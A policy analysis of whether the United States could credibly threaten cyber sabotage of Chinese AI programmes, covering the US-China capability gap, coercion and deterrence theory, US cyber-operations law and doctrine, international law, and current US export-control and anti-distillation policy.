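# US Offensive Cyber Policy and the Threat to Sabotage Rival AI Programmes

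## What it would mean to sabotage an AI programme, and what makes a threat credible

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some American researchers and policy analysts have begun to ask whether one country could hold the other back by damaging its work. One way to do this is an offensive cyber operation, an action taken through computer networks to disrupt, damage or destroy something in another party's systems.

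Suppose US intelligence agencies told the president that a Chinese laboratory was months away from a decisive advance, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match human performance across a wide range of tasks, while superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all of them. Could the president threaten to disrupt the work by cyber attack, and would the threat have any effect? In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

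### Where the two countries stand

American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, probably by six to nine months. The latest estimate is from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an analysis that the technology site Tom's Hardware published on 27 November 2026. Ahmed (2026) writes there that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 on its own capabilities index. Over that period every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. In the spring of 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then, was about eight months behind.

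Other measures make the race look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a public test, down from about 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Stanford University's annual AI Index had already described the gap as "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% difference in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a percentage difference in test scores cannot be converted into months. The LiveBench scores behind the October figure were 83.4 and 81.1, and the few questions that separate two such models may be the hardest ones. CAISI included two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, and it rated DeepSeek V4 well below its maker's own claims. However, CAISI is not a neutral judge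 either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

Impressions of a rival's AI capabilities can change within a week. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing bodies, reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

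All these figures compare models that companies have released or offered for testing. They do not cover the models a Chinese laboratory is running in-house, which the president in the example would need to know about. They do suggest that the example is unlikely, and that an American company would probably get there first, leaving the Chinese government to consider whether to interfere.

### What there is to damage

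Developers make a model in a training run, a long computation on many chips. The run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A project also needs several other things, which differ considerably in how well they would survive an attack.

| Part of the project | Easy to copy? | What recovery from damage involves |
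|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | No | Buying or making new hardware, which is harder for a country under export controls |
| Electricity | No | Little, if operators only have to restore a supply; much more, if they have to replace heavy equipment |
| Code and training methods | Yes | Restoring a backup |
| Training data | Mostly | Restoring a backup, or, after hidden tampering, first finding out what changed |
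| Model weights | Yes | Reloading the last saved copy and repeating the work done since |
| Skilled staff | No | Recruiting and teaching replacements |

A model's weights are the most valuable part of an AI programme and among the easiest to copy, which makes them hard for a saboteur to destroy. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. No operation against a data centre in China would remove those copies. To stop a model from existing, sabotage has to happen before the weights are finished, or at least before they spread.

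Hardware is the better target on this account. Export controls have left China short of computing power, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a round-up of the think tank's work. But the same round-up counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, so an operation that crippled one company would leave at least six others. A large training run could be relatively easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very difficult to notice in time or to prevent, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

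### Spying, sabotage and armed attack

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project by cyber, covert physical or military means (such as a missile strike on a data centre), whereas espionage takes information and leaves the project working. From here on, "sabotage" refers to cyber means unless the text says otherwise. Barnett and Scher describe a series of escalating actions, from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. Their precedents all concern nuclear weapons: Allied sabotage of the German project in the Second World War, US cyber operations against North Korea, and US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, most famously Stuxnet. They add that states have typically resorted to sabotage in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present US-China relations.

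Spying and sabotage can be hard to tell apart inside a network. An intruder with enough access to copy a laboratory's files can often alter them too, and a defender who discovers the intrusion may not be able to tell which was intended. American proposals include both. Besides his exercise on stopping China, Stokes wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

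A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive one aims to stop a future shift in power before any such threat is imminent. Sabotage of a training run would almost always be preventive, however US law might classify it, because training a model does not in itself injure anyone. The government that ordered it would be acting on a shaky forecast of what the rival would later do with the model. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost and could fail to do so.

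### Stopping a rival, deterring it and compelling it

A government can wreck a project without threatening anybody. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the standard work on threats between states, the economist Thomas Schelling called this brute force and contrasted it with coercion. He observes in the first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best in reserve. A surprise operation against a Chinese training cluster can succeed if the defences are weak, but a threat works only if Chinese leaders decide to give way. The historian Tami Davis Biddle remarks in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that soldiers tend to dislike depending on the enemy's cooperation, because they think of themselves as fighting enemies and bargaining with them feels wrong. Yet a capability kept secret for a surprise attack deters no one, because the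 other side does not know that it exists.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect failure or punishment. Deterrence by denial works through the expectation of failure. For example, Chinese leaders would not pay for a giant training run if they were sure that American operators would ruin it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, such as sanctions or damage to something unrelated that the leadership values.

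A threat of denial is more plausible than a threat of punishment, because carrying it out gives the threatener what it wanted in the first place. Schelling illustrates this with nuclear war, in which a hundred million Soviet deaths would not halt a Soviet attack that had already come. Punishing China for a superintelligence it already had would likewise not take it away, and China might by then be much better able to hit back. But the weapon must be very effective for a threat of denial to deter, since a fair chance of a few months' delay would hardly discourage a government that believed superintelligence would be decisive.

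Both kinds of deterrence assume that the rival has not yet begun. Schelling used the word "compellence" for making a rival stop or undo something already under way. "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of his *Arms and Influence*, explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across another's path leaves the other to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car moved has to drive at it, fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. The side that compels must therefore move first, and it must set a deadline that is long enough for the other side to comply but short enough that it has to.

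Washington's threat in the opening example would be of this second type, even if officials called it deterrence. Chinese laboratories are already training models, and Schelling notes that a threat against continuing an existing activity is much like compellence, especially in its timing. If a laboratory were months from success, there would be little time for Washington to issue a warning, for Chinese leaders to debate it and order the laboratory to stop, and for anyone to show that the laboratory had obeyed.

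Schelling's account has two further requirements that fit AI badly. First, the threatener must be able to stop or reverse the pressure when the opponent yields, because otherwise yielding brings no relief. Repeated small disruptions would meet this requirement, but a single attack that destroyed the whole project would leave nothing to bargain about. Second, when compliance means sustained good behaviour, as it would with a pause in AI work, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. An attacker might not be able to repeat an operation that revealed how it got in.

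### What the target has to believe

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener is able and willing to carry it out. Schelling's argument adds that the target must be able to understand the demand and be assured that meeting it will bring relief.

On ability, Barnett and Scher use breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect and disrupt the work in less time than that. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since each side may close the gaps the other has used until no methods remain.

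A threat is credible only if others believe that whoever makes it is willing, as well as able, to carry it out. Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks unmolested past the London police with explosive in his pocket. The chemist says he is protected by "the belief those people have in my will to use the means", not by the explosive itself. Few doubt that a state will defend its own territory, but it must work to convince others that it will take large risks abroad, and a threat against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou requires that kind of persuasion.

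*National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), describes three ways a state can make a threat more credible. It can reduce its own freedom of action, change what it stands to gain or lose later, or manipulate the risk that events get out of control. These methods depend on the opponent noticing them, so they are poorly suited to operations that governments usually keep secret. Slantchev also rejects the common belief that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Pedestrians who step in front of trucks generally make them stop, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the driver. China's ability to retaliate would therefore not by itself make an American threat empty.

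The demand is harder to state for AI than for territory. In Schelling's example, "Stop where you are" is simple, while "Go back" leaves open how far. Barnett and Scher say a red line, a limit whose crossing would bring a response, should be something that outsiders can monitor and that both sides have discussed. One red line they suggest is training a model to an advanced level of skill in cyber operations. But AI tends to improve in small steps, and Schelling warned that an opponent can gradually get past a commitment when no single step is large enough to provoke a reaction. CNAS raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be neither a distinct nor an observable event.

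A threat also needs an assurance, which people who make threats tend to forget. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. Chinese leaders would have to believe that a laboratory that stopped would escape sabotage. They would also consider what American companies would do in the meantime, because if those companies carried on, complying would mean accepting the inferiority that Washington feared for itself. Schelling held that coercion can work only where complying is less bad for the victim than the threatened harm, and here it might well be worse. If Chinese leaders expected sabotage either way, they would have good reason to speed up the work and hide it.

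Opinion divides roughly three ways on what follows from this. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), hold that great powers deter each other from a bid for AI dominance because each can sabotage the other's project, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would stay stable, because it requires rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and they would prefer an internationally agreed halt. Stokes wants Washington to work out in advance when it might intervene against a Chinese project, while opening diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

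## What US law and doctrine allow in offensive cyber operations

No US statute or published directive mentions sabotage of a foreign AI programme. A president who ordered it would rely on the general rules for offensive cyber operations, which mostly set out who must approve an operation and which members of Congress are told about it. These rules contain few outright prohibitions, and presidents and Congress have loosened them considerably since 2012.

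### Who may approve an operation

Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, is the fullest public set of rules. Barack Obama signed the top-secret directive in October 2012, and the Guardian published it in June 2013. Early coverage, such as Estep's *An Aggressive New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2013), focused on Obama's order for a list of potential overseas targets, but the rest of the directive is mostly about procedure.

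PPD-20 divided cyber operations into spying, defence and offence. Defensive operations could reach into foreign networks to stop an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious activity. Everything else counted as offence, which would include an attack on a laboratory that was only training a model.

Obama required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation, including espionage, that the agency planning it thought reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to the economy or to foreign relations, and significant retaliation against the United States. Sabotage of a leading Chinese AI developer would probably have needed his approval because of the risk of retaliation alone. Officials also had to consult other departments and weigh the intelligence they might lose, the risk of retaliation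 and the chance of setting a precedent that other states would follow.

By default, the government also needed the consent of the country where the effects would occur. No government would consent to the sabotage of its own industry, but Obama allowed exceptions. Neither self-defence nor military action he had approved needed consent. In other cases, he could waive the requirement if the need was great enough and the likely result justified the risk.

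Obama also ordered the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies to draft a plan naming systems against which the United States should keep offensive capabilities ready. According to the directive, such capabilities could take considerable time and effort to develop if access and tools for a particular target did not already exist. A threat against an AI laboratory would therefore require someone to decide to prepare the operation long before a president decided whether to use it.

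Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). According to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, critics of the old process thought that consultation between agencies delayed operations unnecessarily, while defenders valued it as a way to work out all the possible repercussions of a cyber attack.

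The government has not published NSPM-13, so outsiders rely on descriptions of it, which differ. Engadget's *White House authorizes military cyber operations* (2018), citing the Washington Post, reported that the memorandum freed the armed forces to take actions below the "use of force", a threshold in international law. Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum* describes a broader power, with blanket authority for the Defense Department to approve operations without asking the president. In March 2020 the department's general counsel spoke more carefully of "well-defined authorities" delegated to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Members of Congress had by then waited more than 17 months to see the document.

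The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13, and by May 2022 there were reports that it was changing the approval process. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged the president to leave the policy alone because the speed it allowed helped deter adversaries, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). NSPM-13's delegation of authority seems to have survived, since the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (August 2026) still treated NSPM-13 as the model for approving military cyber operations.

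The defence secretary could therefore approve many cyber operations without the president, but probably not peacetime sabotage of a Chinese AI company. Such an operation would take long preparation, so it would hardly be time-sensitive, and some versions might amount to a use of force. Even a secretary with the formal power would have strong reason to ask the president before risking a confrontation with China.

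### Military operation or covert action

A secret operation abroad can be either a military operation or a covert action, and different laws govern the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the statutory definition of covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A companion Congressional Research Service paper explains that he must also notify Congress of every covert action. The CIA normally carries them out.

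The statutory definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", and for years lawyers disagreed about whether a secret cyber operation outside a war zone could count as one. Congress settled most of the question in the defence authorisation act for 2019. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code (reproduced by FindLaw) classes clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, and affirms that the armed forces may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities and in places where there is no fighting. The permitted purposes include deterring hostilities and "preparation of the environment", which roughly means gaining access in advance.

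But Congress lets an operation count as "clandestine" only if it meets one of three conditions. It must be part of a military plan that the president or the defence secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by" either of them, deter or defend against attacks and malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States, or support what the armed forces call information-related capabilities. Sabotage of a civilian laboratory does not fit the defensive condition well, because training a model is not an attack. It fits the first condition only on a loose reading, in which the president's direction is enough even if nobody expects a war. A government lawyer could make that argument, and it is hard to see who would have standing to contest it in court.

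Section 1642 of the same act covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president and the defence secretary determine that one of these countries is waging an active, systematic and continuing campaign of attacks on the United States in cyberspace, they may order Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, to take proportional action in foreign networks. They could readily determine this about China, whose hackers have spent years gaining access to American infrastructure, according to US agencies. But the action must be meant to disrupt, defeat or deter those attacks, so the provision might allow an operation against a laboratory whose models ran them, but not against one that was merely ahead in research.

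| | Military operation | Covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Title 10, section 394 | Title 50, section 3093 |
| Who approves | The president, or the defence secretary within delegated limits | The president, in a written finding |
| Who usually carries it out | Cyber Command | The CIA |
| Who hears of it in Congress | The defence committees, at quarterly briefings and within 48 hours after a sensitive operation | The intelligence committees, or only a few leaders in exceptional cases, normally beforehand |
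| How well it fits a civilian AI laboratory in peacetime | Poorly, unless the president treats it as part of a military plan or a response to cyber attacks | Well, if the US role is to stay hidden |

Covert action is thus the more natural route. A finding requires only the president's judgement about foreign policy and national security, not a hostile act by the target. Covert action may also have become easier to use. Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that Trump had signed a secret finding in 2018 that let the CIA approve many covert cyber operations itself and named the same four countries. The government has never confirmed the report.

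The distinction between Title 10 and Title 50 matters less inside the agencies than in the statutes. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024), a law journal article, calls the usual contrast between Title 10 for soldiers and Title 50 for spies misleading, partly because military personnel often support Title 50 activities. The early stages of an operation can also escape close scrutiny under either title. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argues that the 48-hour rule does not change the oversight of preparatory work before conventional military action. If Ali is right, Cyber Command could spend months establishing access to a Chinese data centre before Congress received specific notice.

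Neither a presidential finding nor section 394 is particularly well suited to making a threat. A finding authorises an operation that the government intends never to acknowledge, and section 394 describes clandestine military activity in nearly the same terms. To make Chinese leaders fear sabotage, a president would have to reveal something about a capability that he would be expected to keep secret under either route.

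### Defend forward

US doctrine changed along with the law in 2018. American strategists had hoped to deter cyber attacks by threatening to retaliate, as with nuclear weapons. By 2018 the Pentagon had concluded that this did not work, because Russia, China and others were causing continual harm through intrusions too small to justify a large response. Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", which means staying in constant contact with hostile hackers and trying to frustrate them. The Defense Department's strategy of September 2018 added "defend forward", the doctrine of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside US networks.

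Cyber Command has since acted against Iranian hackers before the 2020 presidential election and against government-aligned groups before the 2022 midterms, according to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. In these cases the target was already attacking the United States or preparing to do so. Defend forward addresses hostile activity in cyberspace, so an official who applied it to an AI laboratory would first have to describe the laboratory as a source of such activity. The official might cite theft from American AI companies, but the operation would then have to target the theft, and stopping the theft would not stop the laboratory's own research.

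The Defense Department became less confident about cyber deterrence as it gained experience. Its 2023 cyber strategy concluded that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect, and recommended combining them with other instruments, such as diplomacy, sanctions and conventional forces. This weakens the case for trying to deter a Chinese AI project by threatening sabotage, although the department was considering how to deter attacks, not research.

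### The strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, Trump published a seven-page national cyber strategy, the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). The 2018 and 2023 strategies ran to 40 and 39 pages, as Defense One reported in *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats*.

The administration's cyber strategy promises "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations. It pledges to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks, to erode their "capacity and capabilities", and to respond outside cyberspace as well as within it. It also promises companies incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. In context, the pledge to erode capabilities concerns people who attack American networks, though read alone it could cover a rival's AI programme. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a Congressional Research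 Service report, similarly finds that the aim of shaping adversaries' behaviour seems to be about malicious activity in cyberspace. The strategy's passages on AI are mostly about protecting American technology, but they include a promise to "frustrate the spread" of certain foreign AI platforms, which is different from preventing their development.

The strategy never names China, Russia or North Korea. It mentions Iran only as the site of a past operation and Venezuela only through its captured president, Nicolás Maduro. It cites the Iran operation and Maduro's capture as evidence that American cyber forces can act quickly and effectively, and says adversaries are "on notice". This is certainly meant as a threat, but it does not specify what any particular country should stop doing or what that country would gain by stopping.

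The strategy was released without the plan that the national cyber director had promised, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the administration would ask for new offensive powers. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that the document lacked even a basic blueprint and that federal agencies had been losing their cyber specialists.

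On 12 August, Trump created a programme under which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Under the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to reach the level of a use of force. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, CSIS regards the memorandum as part of a harder posture towards adversaries in general, but finds that it lacks details on which the effort will depend.

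The programme excludes foreign governments, but it defines a criminal group broadly, as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A private Chinese AI company that hacked an American one to steal its work might fit this definition. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that Trump had such a company in mind, and much of the guidance is in a classified annex.

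In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations as part of a package for US Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China. The Pentagon is carrying out reforms, called Cyber Command 2.0, that give Cyber Command more control over recruitment, training and budgets. Some people would prefer a separate armed service for cyber operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront of Everything’* reports that a senior Pentagon official declined to rule that out in January 2026. These changes would give the president more people and tools if he chose to attack AI laboratories, but they don't create a legal authority to do so.

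### What officials have disclosed about Iran and Venezuela

American officials used to say almost nothing about offensive cyber operations. Since 2025 they have praised them in public, usually without explaining what the operations did.

The best-described case comes from the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unnamed officials told The Record that Cyber Command had disrupted a military system connected to the sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, which helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft. Using intelligence from the National Security Agency, the operators found a weak point elsewhere on the network instead of breaking into the fortified sites. The officials would not identify the weak point. One official said that getting further into the systems of major adversaries, including China, is extraordinarily hard.

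The second case is Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026. Trump said that the lights of Caracas "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise we have", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects". Neither said outright that hackers had cut the power. In *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), experts pointed out to Axios that the lights went out instantly and only in the areas of the raid, and that power returned to several substations within two hours. One of them argued that bomb damage would have taken longer to repair. But Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, warned that spies or local accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

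Videos and photographs also show heavy damage to at least three substations. Experts told Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, that this damage alone could explain the blackout, though they did not rule out a role for hackers. The New York Times later credited Cyber Command with attacks on the power grid, radars and radios, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes "fundamental ambiguity" about what the cyber operations achieved. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a cyber attack can do to a data centre's electricity supply.

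The third operation began on 28 February 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. Two days later, Caine described Cyber Command and Space Command as among the "first movers" and said they had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* cites Caine as saying that the disruption continued through the first 57 hours.

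In all three cases, cyber operations supported an armed attack that was already under way or about to begin. They had to blind or confuse the other side for a few hours or days, and American aircraft or commandos carried out the attack itself. Sabotage of an AI programme would have to do lasting harm without an accompanying attack, and continue to do harm while the victim made repairs. Erica Lonergan of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies considers Iran and Venezuela close to ideal cases for this supporting role, and told The Record that she would not draw inferences from them about a conflict with China.

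An older operation, from June 2019, is a closer match. Although the United States and Iran were not at war, Cyber Command wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. JNS's *US cyberattack hurt Iranian capability to target oil tankers in Persian Gulf*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that Iran was still trying to recover the data and restart some systems about two months later. The damage was the purpose of the operation, as it had been with Stuxnet. But the database belonged to a military force that was attacking ships. No official has acknowledged a peacetime operation against a civilian research company in any country, let alone in China.

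### The limits in international law

The US government accepts that international law applies to cyber operations. The views it has set out in speeches and papers leave room for some kinds of sabotage but very little for others.

The clearest limit is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyber operation counts as force if its physical consequences resemble those of a bomb or missile. His examples were a nuclear meltdown, the opening of a dam above a populated area and the disabling of air traffic control so that aircraft crash. Erasing files or spoiling a training run would probably not count as force, but burning out electrical equipment or starting a fire in a data centre might, especially if it hurt people.

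A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and the United States has long held that this includes an imminent attack. A training run is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one, so sabotage with serious physical effects would be a preventive use of force. The Charter does not allow that without the approval of the Security Council, where China has a veto. Koh added that the United States sees no difference in gravity between a use of force and an armed attack, so any unlawful use of force may justify a forcible response. By that standard, China could claim a right to respond with force to an operation that most other governments would consider too minor to justify it. The Charter also forbids threats of force, so a public warning that the United States would destroy a Chinese data centre could break the rule even if the United States never acted on it.

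Even without using force, a state may not intervene in matters that international law leaves to another state to decide. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that such intervention is unlawful when it is coercive. American officials call this rule narrow, and their standard example of a violation is tampering with another country's election. Each state also decides its own industrial and technological policy, so an effort to make China abandon a line of AI research could well break this rule. It is less clear whether secret sabotage is coercive if the victim thinks its machines have simply failed. An explicit threat, which deterrence needs, would fit the definition of coercion better.

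Governments disagree most about sovereignty. France holds that a cyber operation which penetrates its systems or produces effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty, even without force or coercion. Britain has denied since 2018 that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The US position is between the two. Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, said in March 2020 that state practice was too inconsistent to show a general ban on cyber operations in another country's territory without its consent, if they involve neither force nor prohibited intervention. The US government told the UN in 2021 that such operations could be unlawful in some circumstances, but didn't specify which. If the United States quietly sabotaged a rival's AI programme, it would probably rely on this uncertainty. China, which insists on a broad principle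 of sovereignty in cyberspace, would call the sabotage illegal in any case.

The last limit is political. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one of these, a state should not conduct cyber activity that breaks its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use in providing services to the public. Each country decides what counts as critical. Many data centres that train models also host services for banks, hospitals or government offices, and an attack on a shared electricity supply would affect households too. A data centre used only for training might not seem to provide a service to the public. Still, Washington would find it difficult to argue that China's data centres fall outside the norm, because Trump's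 strategy lists data centres among America's critical infrastructure, along with hospitals and water utilities.

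## What Washington has said about foreign AI programmes

The main US policy documents on AI since October 2024 contain no public threat to sabotage a foreign AI programme. These are Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the March 2026 cyber strategy. Press reports and summaries of the export rules, official warnings and laws of the same period do not describe such a threat either. Officials may still have made one in a hearing, interview or private meeting. Proposals such as Stokes's scenario exercise come from think tanks and are not government policy.

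Published US policy relies on methods other than sabotage. The government restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy, protects American models from theft, and gathers intelligence on rival projects. Since September 2026 it has also had an agreement with Beijing to talk about AI.

### Restricting chips

Export controls are closest to sabotage in purpose, because they are meant to hold back Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. But they deny inputs without damaging anything, and they are public, so Chinese companies know what they cannot buy. A president can also relax them in return for concessions.

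The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the AI Action Plan, the White House also recommended checking where exported chips end up and adding controls on parts for chipmaking machines. But five months later the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but older AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

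On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available. He seems to want Chinese companies to stay behind American ones while remaining customers, which is a much more limited aim than making their projects fail.

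Congress may reduce his freedom to decide. By mid-October the House had passed its 2027 defence authorisation bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Members of both parties have since tried to add chip restrictions to the final text, and Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support the idea. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would deny inputs, as the existing controls do, by permanently barring Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

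### Protecting American models

Biden's October 2024 memorandum treats rivals mainly as a threat to American AI. He made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection and ordered officials to work out how a foreign actor might disrupt the AI supply chain. Both orders were defensive, although the first also involved spying.

The AI passages of the March 2026 cyber strategy are largely defensive too. The White House promises to secure the data, infrastructure and models on which American leadership depends. It also wants to "outcompete" adversaries who sell cheap AI with built-in censorship and surveillance, but winning customers from a Chinese company would not stop it from training models. One promise is partly offensive. The administration plans to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for "network defense and disruption",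 though this would make AI a tool for disruption rather than a target.

US officials have used their strongest language about distillation, which lets Chinese companies benefit from American models without stealing the weights. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities through distillation.

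On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targeted models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the companies spread their requests across different accounts and platforms. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, though that would not mean it directed them.

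The advisory protects US systems by warning the people who run them. It could also help an official justify applying defend forward to a Chinese laboratory, because three agencies have now called the conduct of six leading developers "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The agencies also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. American companies can fight such campaigns by finding and closing suspicious accounts, without an operation in China. If distillation is as important to China's AI industry as the agencies believe, better protection at home could slow Chinese developers at much lower risk than sabotage.

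Congress has legislated on AI sabotage, but to protect American companies. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it told the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare.

### Finding out how far rivals have got

A president who wanted to stop a rival at the last moment would first need to know how close the rival was. The AI Action Plan recommended prioritising intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act goes further by creating an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. The committee must assess how far adversaries and competitors have progressed towards AGI, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that welcomed the provision. It must also analyse threats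 and draw up policies to reduce the risks.

Congress wanted the committee in place by 1 April 2026 and expects a report by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The summaries of section 1535 mention assessment and planning but not attack options. Still, officials planning for a rival reaching AGI would naturally discuss whether to prevent it.

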